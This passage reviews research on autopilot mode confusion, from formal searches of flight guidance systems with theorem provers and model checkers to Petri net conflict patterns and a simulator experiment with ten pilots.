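### Displays that nobody reads

Heymann and Degani's method addresses what information the display must contain and when, but not how to present it. In their models, a two-line message in small grey type and a flashing light are equivalent if they distinguish the same states, and the user model always registers either one. Experiments have found that real pilots sometimes miss mode changes.

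The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, another of Degani's cases, involved both kinds of problem. The ship's GPS antenna cable came loose, and the receiver began estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed. The receiver chirped, but nobody heard it. It also showed "DR" and "SOL" on its panel, in much smaller type than the latitude and longitude the officers were copying onto their chart. The receiver marked the positions it sent to the radar map as invalid, but the map's software ignored the mark and displayed them as usual. More than a day later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket.

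A formal check would have caught the fault in the radar map, which looked the same whether the position was good or bad. It would have passed the receiver's panel, which showed the two modes differently, even though the officers missed the change there too.

Bredereke and Lankenau include the operator's senses in their definition as a translation from events in the world to events in the operator's mind, which can lose or delay an event. In the wheelchair study, this helped them notice that the user cannot see obstacles behind their head, so the wheelchair may brake or swerve for no visible reason. They proposed a light to show when the wheelchair is avoiding something. But predicting which events a distracted person will miss is much harder than working out which obstacles are out of sight. They advise first making sure that operators reliably notice every event that matters for safety,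 and only then verifying the rest. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part, finding out what operators notice, to experiments.

In 64 percent of the surprises Trippe and Mauro studied, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. They recommend displays that show where the programmed automation will take the aircraft, since pilots otherwise tend to discover a programming mistake from its effects. In the speed incident, such a display could have shown the coming acceleration to 300 knots as soon as the copilot selected vertical navigation, though the copilot would still have had to look at it.

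As with the MD-88, changing the automation's rule would have depended less on the pilot's attention. If a dialled speed stayed in force until the pilot cancelled it, selecting vertical navigation would lead from D to B in both the machine and the pilot's mind, and neither error state in the table would be reachable. However, a pilot trained on the old rule would then make the opposite mistake, expecting 300 knots after selecting vertical navigation while the aircraft stayed at 240. That would waste time and fuel but not bring the aircraft closer to the traffic ahead.

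## Searching a flight guidance system for confusing modes

Rushby and Degani both compare an autopilot with a pilot's mental model, which somebody has to write down before the search can begin. From 1998 to 2003, engineers at Rockwell Collins, an American maker of cockpit electronics, tried a search that needs no mental model. With researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and later the University of Minnesota, they turned several of the design features on the 1997 list into formulas. A computer then looked for every point where an autopilot's rules matched one of the formulas.

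### The system

A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's current state with the state set by the crew or the flight management system, and calculates the pitch and roll commands needed to remove the difference. These commands appear on the pilots' main display as guidance cues, and the autopilot follows them when it is engaged. The studies cover the mode logic, which determines which modes are active, but not the control laws, which are the equations that calculate the commands.

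*Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) uses an invented flight guidance system for a business jet or commuter aircraft. Rockwell Collins based it on several real systems, but left out sensor failures and the most complex vertical navigation modes. The version Miller and Potts analysed has a flight director, which turns the guidance on and off, and seven modes. Roll, Heading, Navigation and lateral Go Around control the aircraft's direction. Pitch, Vertical Speed and vertical Go Around control its climb or descent. The model has fourteen kinds of event, nine of which count as crew actions.

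Exactly one lateral and one vertical mode must be active while the flight director is on, and none can be active while it is off. Roll and Pitch are the defaults, so when a pilot turns Heading off by pressing the heading button while Heading is active, Roll becomes active.

### From a design feature to a formula

The invariant for the MD-88 describes a single state, but an indirect mode change is a step from one state to another. A formula for an indirect mode change must therefore include the old state s, the event e, and the next state, next(s, e). It must also specify which events count as crew actions, written here as crew(e).

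In 1998, Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, gave this formula for an indirect mode change:

not crew(e) and next(s, e) ≠ s

An ignored input is the reverse, a crew action that changes no mode:

crew(e) and next(s, e) = s

A formula for one input that changes several modes has to count. If the state has three parts (flight director, lateral mode and vertical mode), the formula is

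crew(e) and next(s, e) differs from s in at least two parts.

The grouping matters because, if each of the seven modes counted separately, every ordinary change from Roll to Heading would be two changes, with one mode going off and another coming on. The formula also leaves out the word *unintended*, which the 1997 list uses to describe side effects. Nothing in s, e or next(s, e) records what the pilot intended.

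A simplified five-state version of the system shows what the formulas detect. The wheel in the table sets the desired pitch angle in Pitch mode and the desired rate of climb in Vertical Speed mode. Overspeed means the aircraft starts to fly too fast, which turns the flight director on if it is off.

| State before | Heading button | Vertical speed button | Wheel | Overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
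| Off | Heading, Pitch | Roll, Vertical Speed | Off | Roll, Pitch |
| Roll, Pitch | Heading, Pitch | Roll, Vertical Speed | Roll, Pitch | Roll, Pitch |
| Heading, Pitch | Roll, Pitch | Heading, Vertical Speed | Heading, Pitch | Heading, Pitch |
| Roll, Vertical Speed | Heading, Vertical Speed | Roll, Pitch | Roll, Vertical Speed | Roll, Vertical Speed |
| Heading, Vertical Speed | Roll, Vertical Speed | Heading, Pitch | Heading, Vertical Speed | Heading, Vertical Speed |

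The search flags eight of the twenty entries. Overspeed with the flight director off causes an indirect mode change. Wheel input is ignored in all five states. The heading and vertical speed buttons each change all three parts of the state when the flight director is off, because the flight director cannot come on without a lateral and a vertical mode.

Few of these hits would trouble a pilot. In four of the wheel's five hits, the wheel works as intended, and the search counts it as ignored only because the model has no variable for pitch angle or rate of climb. The fifth is more interesting because, with the flight director off, pressing the vertical speed button turns the flight director on, but turning the wheel beside the button does nothing.

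### What the first searches found

Butler and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS, a program that helps a person construct a proof and checks each step. They tried to prove statements they knew to be false, such as that the system never ignores a crew input, and the proofs failed at the exceptions. One proof could be completed only if the flight director had been on before the pilot turned the wheel. The rules don't guarantee this, so turning the wheel with the flight director off had to be an exception.

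Miller and Potts collected the exceptions, excluded them from the statement and tried the proof again. It succeeded in a little over a minute, which showed that their list of seven ignored inputs was complete. The SYNC switch in the list is a button that cancels Go Around.

| Crew action | When it counts as ignored | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Engages the autopilot | Not in Go Around | The autopilot starts to fly the aircraft |
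| Presses the go-around button | Already in Go Around | No mode changes |
| Presses SYNC | Not in Go Around | No mode changes |
| Presses SYNC | Flight director off | No mode changes |
| Releases SYNC | Always | No mode changes |
| Turns the wheel | Flight director off | No mode changes |
| Turns the wheel | In Pitch mode | The desired pitch angle changes |

The first entry appears because Miller and Potts's formula for a mode change covers the flight director and the seven modes but not whether the autopilot is engaged. Engaging the autopilot can therefore count as an input with no effect.

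A similar search found three indirect mode changes. In the first, overspeed turns on the flight director or its cues. In the second, Navigation mode captures its target signal, which is what a pilot arms it to do. In the third, Navigation mode becomes ready to capture after being armed for a set minimum time. Miller and Potts say that a crew could hardly detect this third change and that it probably should not count as a mode change.

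The proof shows that the list is complete, but not that every entry belongs on it. For instance, engaging the autopilot when the flight director is off turns the director on, so the first entry covers some cases in which the modes do change. Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, repeated the study with other tools and found two entries unnecessary. One was pressing SYNC with the flight director off, which the entry above it already covers.

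The other was the second press of the go-around button. In the rules that Lüttgen and Carreno print, the button can only turn lateral Go Around on, but it can turn vertical Go Around on and off. A second press therefore leaves the aircraft in lateral Go Around with Pitch as its vertical mode. This violates what Butler and colleagues had given as an example of a key safety property, that one Go Around mode is active exactly when the other is. Miller and Potts list this constraint among those they had not yet put into the model. The list described the second press as doing nothing, but it was a better candidate for review than most of the seven entries.

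### Three model checkers and a theorem prover

Lüttgen and Carreno wanted to know whether model checking would be easier than theorem proving for this kind of search. They translated the rules for three model checkers and tested about thirty properties.

| Tool | Size of the search | Time | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murφ | 242 states, 3,388 transitions | Under 2 seconds | Rules carry over easily from PVS | Needs a stored copy of the old modes |
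| SMV | 3,388 states | Just over half a second | Formulas can refer to the next state | Rules read like a description of a circuit |
| Spin | 242 states, 3,389 transitions | Under 2 seconds | Replays an error step by step | Needs a stored copy of the old modes |

The searches are the same size, although the table seems to show otherwise. Any of the fourteen events can occur in any of the 242 states, which makes 3,388 combinations. SMV counts each combination as a state. (Spin's extra transition is a dummy.)

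Murφ can only test one state at a time, as in Rushby's work on the MD-88. To check whether a mode had changed, Lüttgen and Carreno had to add variables that store the previous modes. These variables were unnecessary in SMV because its temporal logic has an operator, AX, that means "in every next state", so a formula can compare the modes before and after an event directly.

Lüttgen and Carreno found the tools' error traces quicker to interpret than a failed proof, which requires a better understanding of the system. They preferred Spin for tracking down the causes of errors because it highlights the responsible line of the model, although it crashed on the two deliberately false properties after writing out the error. They warn that the example is too small for a fair comparison of the tools' speed.

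How an analyst builds the model can matter more than the choice of tool. Naydich and Nowakowski (1998) had already tried Spin on a variant of the same system. Lüttgen and Carreno report that the earlier model had too many states to search, and suspect that this was largely because of how it was built.

### A model of realistic size

In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003) applied the method to a model that they describe as representative of a real system in size and complexity. The model has 41 input variables and 16 small state machines, and its description is about 160 pages long. They wrote it in a notation meant for pilots and managers as well as programmers, and software translated it for PVS and NuSMV, a successor to SMV.

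The title refers to the word "shall" in engineers' requirements. Miller and colleagues translated 281 of these requirements from English into temporal logic, and NuSMV could check them all in less than an hour. Under one requirement, pressing the heading switch shall select Heading mode if it is not already selected. The check found two exceptions. The system has a left and a right half, and the half on standby ignores the switch. The switch also has no effect if a more important event arrives at the same moment.

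Simultaneous events caused a class of errors, some of which put the model into an unsafe state. For example, a pilot might press a switch just as the system captures a navigation signal. The MD-88 event was nearly such a coincidence. Miller and colleagues ranked the events by importance and made the system discard the lower-ranked one when two conflict. This removes the unsafe states, but the system now sometimes ignores a pilot's input by design.

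They then used PVS to look for several possible sources of mode confusion, including ignored inputs, unintended side effects, hidden modes and insufficient feedback. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) is devoted to this analysis. In Miller and colleagues' example, a pilot presses the flight director switch while the cues are showing and the aircraft is flying too fast, and nothing happens. In the 1999 system, the same press would have hidden the cues and left the modes on display. Miller and Potts had defended this partly because a pilot who sees the cues disappear knows that the system has registered the press. Under the newer rule, the cues stay in view during an overspeed, but the pilot no longer gets that confirmation.

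One property that matters a great deal for mode confusion is that any two states with different modes should look different to the pilots. Miller and colleagues needed PVS for this property because the temporal logic they used with NuSMV describes states that follow one another, and two states with different modes need not do so. Miller and Potts had found a case that nearly violated the property by looking at a mock-up of the cockpit. Arming Navigation and arming Approach produced the same text on the main display, and only the lamps beside the two buttons differed.

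### Sorting the hits

Miller and Potts say repeatedly that people have to review each hit, and their examples show why. In the 1999 system, the flight director switch normally turns the flight director off, but with the autopilot engaged it only hides the cues. This is inconsistent, but aircraft rules require the modes to stay on display while the autopilot is flying. Turning the wheel in altitude hold cancels the hold and selects Pitch, but turning it in Vertical Speed does not select Pitch. Miller and Potts leave open whether this confuses pilots or is what they would expect.

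The formulas do not represent what the pilot expects, so they report even changes that the pilot's mental model allows for, such as a normal level-off. Rushby's method ignores these changes and so leaves fewer harmless results to sort through. But the formulas do not depend on an analyst's guess about what pilots believe, and analysts can use them without knowing in advance which part of the system is confusing.

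The formulas can also miss the step that causes the harm. Applied to Rushby's model of the MD-88, the formula for indirect changes would report the autopilot's move into capture mode. None of the three formulas would report the captain's turn of the wheel, because it was a crew action, had an effect and changed only the pitch mode. A reviewer would see only the move into capture mode, which looks harmless, and would have to work out the rest of the event.

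The choice of what to model also limits the results. Miller and Potts cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 184 incidents involving mode awareness, in which 74 percent of the errors concerned vertical navigation. Their model left out the complex vertical navigation modes. They had also not yet added altitude select, the mode for levelling off at a chosen altitude, because it was among the more complicated ones. Nor could the model have revealed the problem in the Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994. During a test of a simulated engine failure, that aircraft unexpectedly entered a mode for acquiring an altitude, the only mode without protection against extreme pitch. The protection belongs to the control laws, so a model of the mode logic alone would not show that it was missing.

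Reviewers need something easier to read than formulas. Miller and Potts connected a running version of the model to the mock-up and displayed the modes as they changed. The display showed that arming the lateral half of an approach makes it the active lateral mode, so choosing another lateral mode cancels it. The vertical half stays armed in the background when the vertical mode changes. Several inspections of the written specification had missed this difference. Demonstrations prompted lively debates among pilots, designers and human factors experts, though the pilots were noncommittal about using the display for training.

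### Products and certification

Rockwell Collins used the tools on a real product, the ADGS-2100, which supplies cockpit displays for large commercial aircraft. Cofer, Whalen and Miller report that the engineers wrote its software requirements as 593 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end of the project, they were running the checks after every change. A timeline in Miller (2012), *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, runs from the mode confusion study through this product to DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the standard for certifying airborne software.

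Industry adopted the checking of requirements. The 98 errors were places where the design departed from what its engineers had asked for. If the requirements call for a confusing mode change, software that makes the change will pass the check. Checking for confusion needs some account of the pilot, which certification has been slower to adopt. In 2023 Wang and Pinto observed that safety analyses have traditionally included the human operator only as a safeguard against the system's hazards. They argue that such analyses should also model how operators fail, particularly through mode confusion.

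## Predicting conflicts in a test autopilot with Petri nets

A model of the pilot can be as small as one token in a Petri net. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, working in Toulouse at the research agency Onera and the aerospace institute ISAE, developed such a model by drawing nets of two real conflicts and looking for what they had in common. One conflict involved altitude capture on the MD-88, and the other involved Onera's own drone.

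### The drone that skipped a waypoint

In July 2011, the unmanned helicopter Ressac confused its operators by skipping a waypoint after a spell of rain. Onera was testing the planning software and did not intend to surprise them. The automatic mission had three phases: flying to waypoint alpha, then to beta, then to gamma. Two pilots ran the mission, one at the ground control station and one in the field. Regulations also required a safety pilot, who could cut off the automation with a switch. During phase 1, the safety pilot took over and accidentally crossed alpha, and the software moved on to phase 2.

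Ressac had a rule that should have prevented this. Pizziol and colleagues report that it could change phase only in the automatic modes among its five piloting modes. The safety pilot's emergency mode was not automatic, but it used the helicopter's off-the-shelf equipment. Onera's software received no signal from the switch and kept recording waypoints as though it were still flying the helicopter.

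Pizziol and colleagues drew one net for the software and one for the people. The people's net follows the written procedure, including the branch in which the safety pilot takes over. Whenever the software changes phase, it sends a message to the screen at the ground control station. The message moves the people's token to the next phase, but only if their net is in automatic piloting.

| Event | Who is flying | Software's phase | Phase in the people's procedure |
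|---|---|---|---|
| Mission starts | Software | 1 | 1 |
| Rain begins | Safety pilot | 1 | 1 |
| Helicopter crosses waypoint alpha | Safety pilot | 2 | 1 |
| Safety pilot hands control back | Software | 2 | 1 |

The software sent the message about waypoint alpha while the safety pilot was flying, so it had no effect on the people's net. Because the software will not send it again, the transition that should move the people's token from phase 1 to phase 2 is dead, and the token stays in phase 1 for the rest of the mission.

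In 2012 Pizziol and colleagues called the software's change of phase a hidden transition. In their 2014 paper, they call a transition hidden if the automation gives no notice of it, and unseen if the automation gives notice but the pilot misses it. By those definitions the drone's change was unseen, because the software did send its message. A designer can fix a hidden transition by adding a notice, but an unseen one already has a notice, and the pilot might miss a second one too.

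### The pattern and its variants

The general pattern is much like the net of the invented autopilot with Climb and Hold modes. One setting has two states, S1 and S2. One token marks the autopilot's actual state, and another marks the state the pilot is aware of. The pilot's button is a shared transition that moves both tokens from S1 to S2.

If the autopilot makes the change by itself and the pilot does not notice, only the autopilot's token moves, and the shared transition is dead.

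Pizziol and colleagues derive two variants to cover the other groups of design features, operator authority limits and side effects. With an authority limit, the pilot's command moves both tokens to S2, and then the autopilot returns to S1 without notifying the pilot. For example, a pilot might select a descent and the autopilot then return to altitude hold. The pilot's token stays in S2, and the shared transition is dead because the pilot's S1 place is empty.

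A side effect involves two settings, such as the lateral mode and the vertical mode. When the pilot presses the heading button, the pilot's and the autopilot's tokens for the lateral mode both move. The press also moves the autopilot's token for the vertical mode from S3 to S4, but the pilot's token stays in S3, so any shared transition from S3 is then dead.

| Pattern | Autopilot's state | State the pilot is aware of | Empty place that blocks the shared transition |
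|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic change | S2 | S1 | Autopilot's S1 |
| Authority limit | S1 | S2 | Pilot's S1 |
| Side effect | S4 | S3 | Autopilot's S3 |

The tokens disagree in every row, but Pizziol and colleagues look for dead transitions instead of having a program compare the tokens. They argue that for a comparison, an analyst would first have to list every possible inconsistency, which is hardly feasible. For example, both of the drone's nets contain a place for nominal piloting, but one refers to the state of the software and the other to the state of the people, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. A dead transition is a property of the net itself, so a program can find it without any information about what the places mean.

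A dead transition does not always indicate a conflict. After an ordinary press of the button, both tokens are in S2, and the shared transition cannot fire unless the net contains a way back to S1. In the drone's net, the transition from phase 1 to phase 2 is also dead after a perfect mission. An analyst has to separate these harmless cases from the conflicts, and Pizziol and colleagues do so by matching the dead transitions against their patterns. Each pattern shows two tokens in places that don't match, so this comes close to comparing the tokens directly. That comparison would be easy to write in a net built from matching pairs of places, as it was for Rushby's invariant on the MD-88.

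The pattern suggests two repairs. The designer can prevent the autopilot from making the change on its own, or make sure that the pilot finds out about it. On the drone, a signal from the safety pilot's switch would have let the software stop counting waypoints during manual flight. Telling the team about the new phase would have been the weaker repair, because people can miss or misread a message, and the software had already sent one.

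### An autopilot built for the test

For the 2014 study, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot with rules inspired by several modern ones. The pilot sets a heading, a target altitude and a vertical speed, and can level off at any time by pushing the vertical speed knob. Three rules let the autopilot act on its own.

If the speed gets within 5 knots of the maximum while the aircraft is level or descending, the autopilot slows the aircraft by climbing at 1,000 feet per minute. If the aircraft goes beyond its speed limits, the autopilot disconnects. If the target altitude contradicts the vertical speed, as when the target is above the aircraft and the pilot has selected a descent, the autopilot levels off.

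They then modelled the pilot and the autopilot as a Petri net and searched it. They found three automatic transitions, labelled T1, T2 and T3, that were certain to leave another transition dead.

| Conflict | Starting point | Trigger | What the autopilot does | What the pilot's token still shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, unwanted climb | Level flight | Speed nears the maximum | Climbs | Level flight |
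| T2, disconnection | Autopilot on, speed near the maximum | Speed exceeds the maximum | Disconnects | Autopilot on |
| T3, halted descent | Descent | Speed nears the maximum | Levels off | Descent |

For simplicity, T3 combines two of the rules into one step. The high speed calls for a climb, but a climb contradicts the target altitude, which is below the aircraft, so the autopilot levels off.

The display gives some sign of all three events. During the unwanted climb, the actual vertical speed appears in red on the main display and no longer matches the selected one. During the halted descent, the display shows that the speed protection has acted. When the autopilot disconnects, its label disappears from the display, but the usual warning sound does not play because the cockpit cannot sound two alarms at once and the overspeed chime has priority. Pizziol and colleagues judged the indication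 of the unwanted climb too poor for a pilot to perceive, and drew the net accordingly. Without that judgement, the search would not have found the dead transition.

All three conflicts are instances of the automatic-change pattern. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the patterns for authority limits and side effects.

### Ten pilots who knew what was coming

The ten volunteers, nine men and a woman, were French defence staff from the ISAE campus. They had flown between 55 and 12,000 hours, with a mean of about 3,000, but averaged only about 314 hours in automated cockpits. They flew from the left seat of a moving simulator that behaved like a twin-engine aircraft.

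Pizziol and colleagues prepared the pilots thoroughly, telling them the experiment's real purpose and warning them that they would meet abnormal situations. A 20-minute tutorial explained the autopilot's rules and illustrated each abnormal rule with a real flight on which it had confused a crew. The pilots had to explain every slide and recall the rules correctly at least twice before they could enter the simulator. An hour of training followed, in which the experimenters triggered each of the three automatic behaviours and the pilots explained what was happening and recovered from it. The pilots repeated the rules once more at the end of the training, and the 15-minute test flight began straight afterwards.

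The flight started at Toulouse-Blagnac airport with a clearance to climb to 3,000 feet. At 1,000 feet the controller assigned a new heading and a speed of 176 knots, close to the 180-knot limit for the take-off flap setting. At 1,200 feet the controller ordered the pilot to level off at once, because another aircraft was approaching 600 feet above. The aircraft began to level off, the speed reached 176 knots, and the autopilot started to climb towards the traffic.

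The controller later cleared the aircraft to climb to 11,000 feet. At 10,700 feet, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnected, so nothing would stop the climb at 11,000 feet. Five minutes later, the controller cleared the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet and, during the descent, told the pilot to accelerate to 325 knots. That speed was within 5 knots of the limit, and the autopilot halted the descent.

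Pizziol and colleagues scored a conflict as having occurred if the flight data showed that the automatic transition had fired. They scored it as detected if the pilot said something like "What is going on here?" or took an action the experimenters considered relevant. They scored it as solved if the pilot kept within a set distance of the correct altitude or descent path.

| Result | T1, unwanted climb | T2, disconnection | T3, halted descent |
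|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who met the conflict | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Detected it | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Took a relevant action | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Solved it | 1 | 7 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the unwanted climb by slowing the aircraft before the speed got too high. Another did not encounter the halted descent because they had not accelerated as instructed.

The figures in the paper's abstract differ slightly from those in its table of results. The abstract reports that eight pilots failed to notice the unwanted climb, but the table shows that seven failed to detect it and an eighth detected it without solving it. The abstract also reports that all nine pilots detected the halted descent, whereas the table shows eight. The discrepancy may come from the two ways of collecting evidence. The tables record what pilots said and did during the flight, while all eight who failed to solve the unwanted climb said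 in the debriefing that they had not noticed it.

### Why the three conflicts went differently

The unwanted climb came at a busy moment. The pilots said afterwards that they had been concentrating on the control panel, where they were entering one clearance after another. Pizziol and colleagues connect this with an earlier study, carried out with the French safety board, in which work on the panel during critical phases of flight took attention away from the main flight instruments. (Attentional tunnelling is a more extreme form of the same problem.)

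The pilots also had very little time. The other aircraft was 600 feet above them and the minimum separation was 500 feet, so they failed if they rose more than 100 feet, which takes six seconds at 1,000 feet per minute. The successful pilot first acted after nine seconds, presumably because the aircraft took a few seconds to build up its rate of climb. In the other conflicts, pilots could deviate by up to 500 feet. An aircraft climbing from 10,700 feet at the assigned 1,500 feet per minute would take 32 seconds to reach 11,500 feet, and one that levelled off during a descent of 1,000 feet per minute would be 500 feet off its path after 30 seconds. The scoring may therefore explain part of the difference in success rates, but it cannot explain why seven pilots did not detect the unwanted climb at all.

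The disconnection came at a quiet moment, and the pilots were watching the altimeter because the aircraft was about to level off. They saw the aircraft pass 11,000 feet and keep going. Half of them still needed 18 seconds or more to take their first relevant action, although they only had to press the autopilot button. Acting quickly did not guarantee success, since two of the three pilots who failed had acted within nine seconds.

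In the halted descent, eight pilots saw that something was wrong, but five found no relevant action to take. The other three acted, after 25, 27 and 40 seconds, and only the quickest solved the conflict. In the debriefing, one pilot claimed to understand what the autopilot had done, and the rest thought it had failed. The pilots had practised both rules within the previous hour or so, but separately. Pizziol and colleagues suggest that combining the rules made the situation harder to understand.

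They used Cochran's Q test to check whether the three success rates differed by more than chance. The test compares several yes-or-no results from the same people, and it gave Q = 6.4, with p below 0.05. The figure can be reproduced from the eight pilots who met all three conflicts. One of them solved the unwanted climb, five the disconnection and one the halted descent, for a total of seven solutions. The formula is

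Q = (k − 1)(k ΣC² − N²) / (kN − ΣR²),

where k is the number of conflicts, C the number of solutions for each conflict, R the number for each pilot and N the total. Here ΣC² is 1 + 25 + 1 = 27. Three of the pilots solved nothing, three solved one conflict and two solved two, so ΣR² is 11. This gives

Q = 2 × (3 × 27 − 49) / (21 − 11) = 6.4.

The result is only just significant. The three pilots who solved nothing provide no evidence about which conflict is harder, so the test depends on the other five. If the conflicts that each of these five solved were purely a matter of chance, there would be 3⁵ = 243 equally likely outcomes, and 12 of them would produce a Q at least as large, a probability of 0.049.

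Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that everyone faced the conflicts in the same order. Order, workload, time allowed and type of conflict all varied together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They recommend testing each conflict at several levels of workload.

### What the predictions were worth

Pizziol and colleagues write that their method produces no false positives, because it detects only conflicts that may remain unsolved. This is nearly true by definition, since almost any situation may remain unsolved by some pilot. They also counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some participants failed to solve a conflict that occurred, so one failure in ten would have been enough.

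A stricter test would have included automatic transitions that the net did not flag, such as a normal level-off at the target altitude. If pilots had coped with those and failed on T1, T2 and T3, the experiment would have shown that the search could tell dangerous transitions from harmless ones. Without them, it shows only that pilots had trouble with three transitions in an autopilot whose designers already knew from the literature what confuses pilots.

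They do not claim that the method finds every conflict, partly because the pattern depends on the pilot's token being out of date. The crew at Tahiti, for example, knew that the autothrottle was adding power. In a net of that landing approach, both tokens would move together, and the pattern would not reveal the crew's struggle with the autothrottle. The patterns have this limit because the 2012 paper covers only knowledge conflicts.

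The net correctly predicted that all three transitions could cause trouble, but it gave the correct reason for only one. In the unwanted climb, the autopilot climbed without the pilot being aware of it, as the net describes. During the disconnection, every pilot found out that something was wrong. Some may well have missed the disconnection itself, but they could see the altimeter, and the net has no transition by which the aircraft's behaviour corrects the pilot's token. This omission is serious because Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover surprises from the aircraft's behaviour. During the halted descent, most pilots noticed the change but misunderstood it, which the net also cannot represent.

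Ten pilots are too few to establish how dangerous these conflicts are. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 percent. Pizziol and colleagues consider the disconnection critical despite the seven successes, because aviation rules require an event with catastrophic consequences to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. They also point out that their general aviation pilots had less experience of automation than airline pilots. However, airline pilots do not normally meet an abnormal mode change an hour after practising it, so recent practice may have helped the participants as much as their inexperience hindered them.

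Pizziol and colleagues propose regular training on these situations, but the case for it is weakened by the fact that these pilots had just had such training and eight out of nine still climbed towards the traffic. Changing the autopilot's rules seems more effective to Pizziol and colleagues, but it isn't always possible. For instance, an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves its flight envelope, because no control law can fly it there. They also suggest displaying the reason for a change in the autopilot's behaviour, which a program could work out from the events that led to it. For the halted descent, the message might read that the aircraft has levelled off because its speed is excessive and its vertical speed is inconsistent with its target. This would help pilots who have noticed the problem and think the autopilot has failed, but it would do little for those who are looking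 at the control panel.

### The objection to assumed mental models

Pizziol and colleagues developed their nets partly because Rushby's method requires the analyst to assume what the pilot believes about the autopilot. Pilots' knowledge can be imperfect in many ways, and a search based on one assumed set of beliefs can find only the surprises that follow from it.

Pizziol and colleagues left pilots' beliefs out of their net of the MD-88, but their 2014 patterns include a token for what the pilot is aware of. They call this "objective situation awareness" and infer it from the pilot's actions and the autopilot's notices. They assume that pilots are always aware of their own actions, know the autopilot's logic and understand every notice they perceive. The analyst decides which notices the pilot misses.

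This is also a mental model. Its pilot knows exactly how the automation works but does not always notice what it does, whereas Rushby's first MD-88 pilot notices everything but has imperfect knowledge. Each can make mistakes that the other cannot. An analyst using the awareness token would never find the trap in the MD-88's vertical speed wheel if they assumed that the pilot knew the rule and saw the change to ALT CAP. The unwanted climb would not have surprised Rushby's pilot if the analyst had copied his mental model from the tutorial, which explained the rule correctly.

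The awareness token lets an analyst go through an autopilot's automatic transitions one at a time and check what happens if the pilot misses each one, without inventing a mistaken belief for any of them. This is a practical advantage because most people would accept that a pilot may miss a notice, whereas a particular false belief needs some evidence. But Rushby's method can allow for missed notices too, since his "whoops" rule, which reverses the pilot's belief at an arbitrary moment, has much the same effect as one.

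The halted descent is the strongest evidence against the assumption of perfect knowledge. The pilots had recited the rules and noticed that the descent had stopped, yet nearly all of them drew the wrong conclusion. They knew each rule but could not work out under pressure what two rules would do together. A model of that failure has to represent what pilots believe or how they reason, which Pizziol and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

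### A token in several places

In an ordinary Petri net, the analyst has to choose whether a pilot notices a change or misses it. Pizziol and colleagues proposed keeping both possibilities in the model. They drew on *Possibilistic Petri nets* (Cardoso, Valette and Dubois, 1999), which combined Petri nets with possibility logic so that a marking could be imprecise, or fuzzy, when knowledge of the system is poor.

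Suppose the autopilot changes from S1 to S2 and displays a notice. The autopilot's token moves to S2 as usual. The net uses a pseudo-firing to spread the pilot's token over three places, because the pilot may have missed the change (S1), noticed it (S2) or misread the notice (S3). The marking stays uncertain until the pilot does something that helps to resolve it.

Each alternative can have a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, where 0 means impossible and 1 means fully possible. Unlike probabilities, the degrees do not have to add up to 1. This suits cockpit analysis, because an analyst may be confident that pilots miss a light more easily than they press the wrong button but have no reliable figures for either.

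An example with invented figures shows how the net could be used to interpret a pilot's action. The autopilot has disconnected. It is fully possible that the pilot noticed (1) and quite possible that the pilot didn't (0.8). The pilot then dials in a new target altitude and waits for the aircraft to climb, which makes sense only if the autopilot is on. A pilot who knew it was off would do this only by a slip, which has a possibility of 0.2. Each explanation is as possible as its least possible part.

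| Explanation | Awareness | Action | Possibility of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the disconnection, then made a slip | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missed the disconnection, then acted sensibly | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The missed notice is the better explanation, so a warning system could repeat the notice. Pizziol and colleagues reason similarly that when a pilot makes an error, the model should search earlier events for a notice that would make the action normal if the pilot had missed it.

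They list three assumptions about the pilot's mental model behind this version: the model agrees with the operations manual, the pilot may lose notices, and lost notices are more likely than slips and errors. They also consider adding beliefs that contradict the manual, which they would learn from a database of pilots' past errors. Their approach would then differ from Rushby's only in treating a false belief as one possibility among several, so the net would always allow for a pilot who has received and understood everything.

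Such a system has to wait for the pilot to do something revealing, which would have been a problem in the simulator. During the unwanted climb, most of the pilots kept entering clearances on the panel, as they would have done in level flight. Those actions don't show whether a pilot has missed the climb or has seen it and not yet reacted, and the aircraft took only about six seconds to come too close to the traffic.

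### What became of the method

Pizziol's doctoral thesis, *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (2013), contains the conflict pattern, the experiment and a possibilistic version for detecting conflicts in real time. The 2014 article still describes that version as needing further development before it could be tested in real-time missions.

In the thesis, Pizziol also studies whether people can undo their mistakes, and defines a scale of reversibility and a check that grades an operator's actions on it. Pizziol, Tessier and colleagues (2015) continued this work in *Action reversibility in human-machine systems* with Feary, whose terms for automated, armed and inhibited behaviour they had used earlier. Checking reversibility usefully complements the search for dead transitions. In Degani's speed incident, the copilot could restore the restriction by dialling 240 knots again, and a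 designer may be able to tolerate a confusing transition if it is that easy to reverse. Dehais moved towards help in the cockpit, and in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015) looked for solutions that work in real time.

De Rezende, Julia and Cardoso apply possibilistic nets outside aviation in *Inconsistency recovery in Business Processes using a possibilistic WorkFlow net*. They model office procedures that people do not follow exactly, with uncertainty about both where the token is and whether a transition has fired. The idea is easier to apply in an office than in a cockpit, because a program there usually has more than a few seconds to work out what somebody has done.

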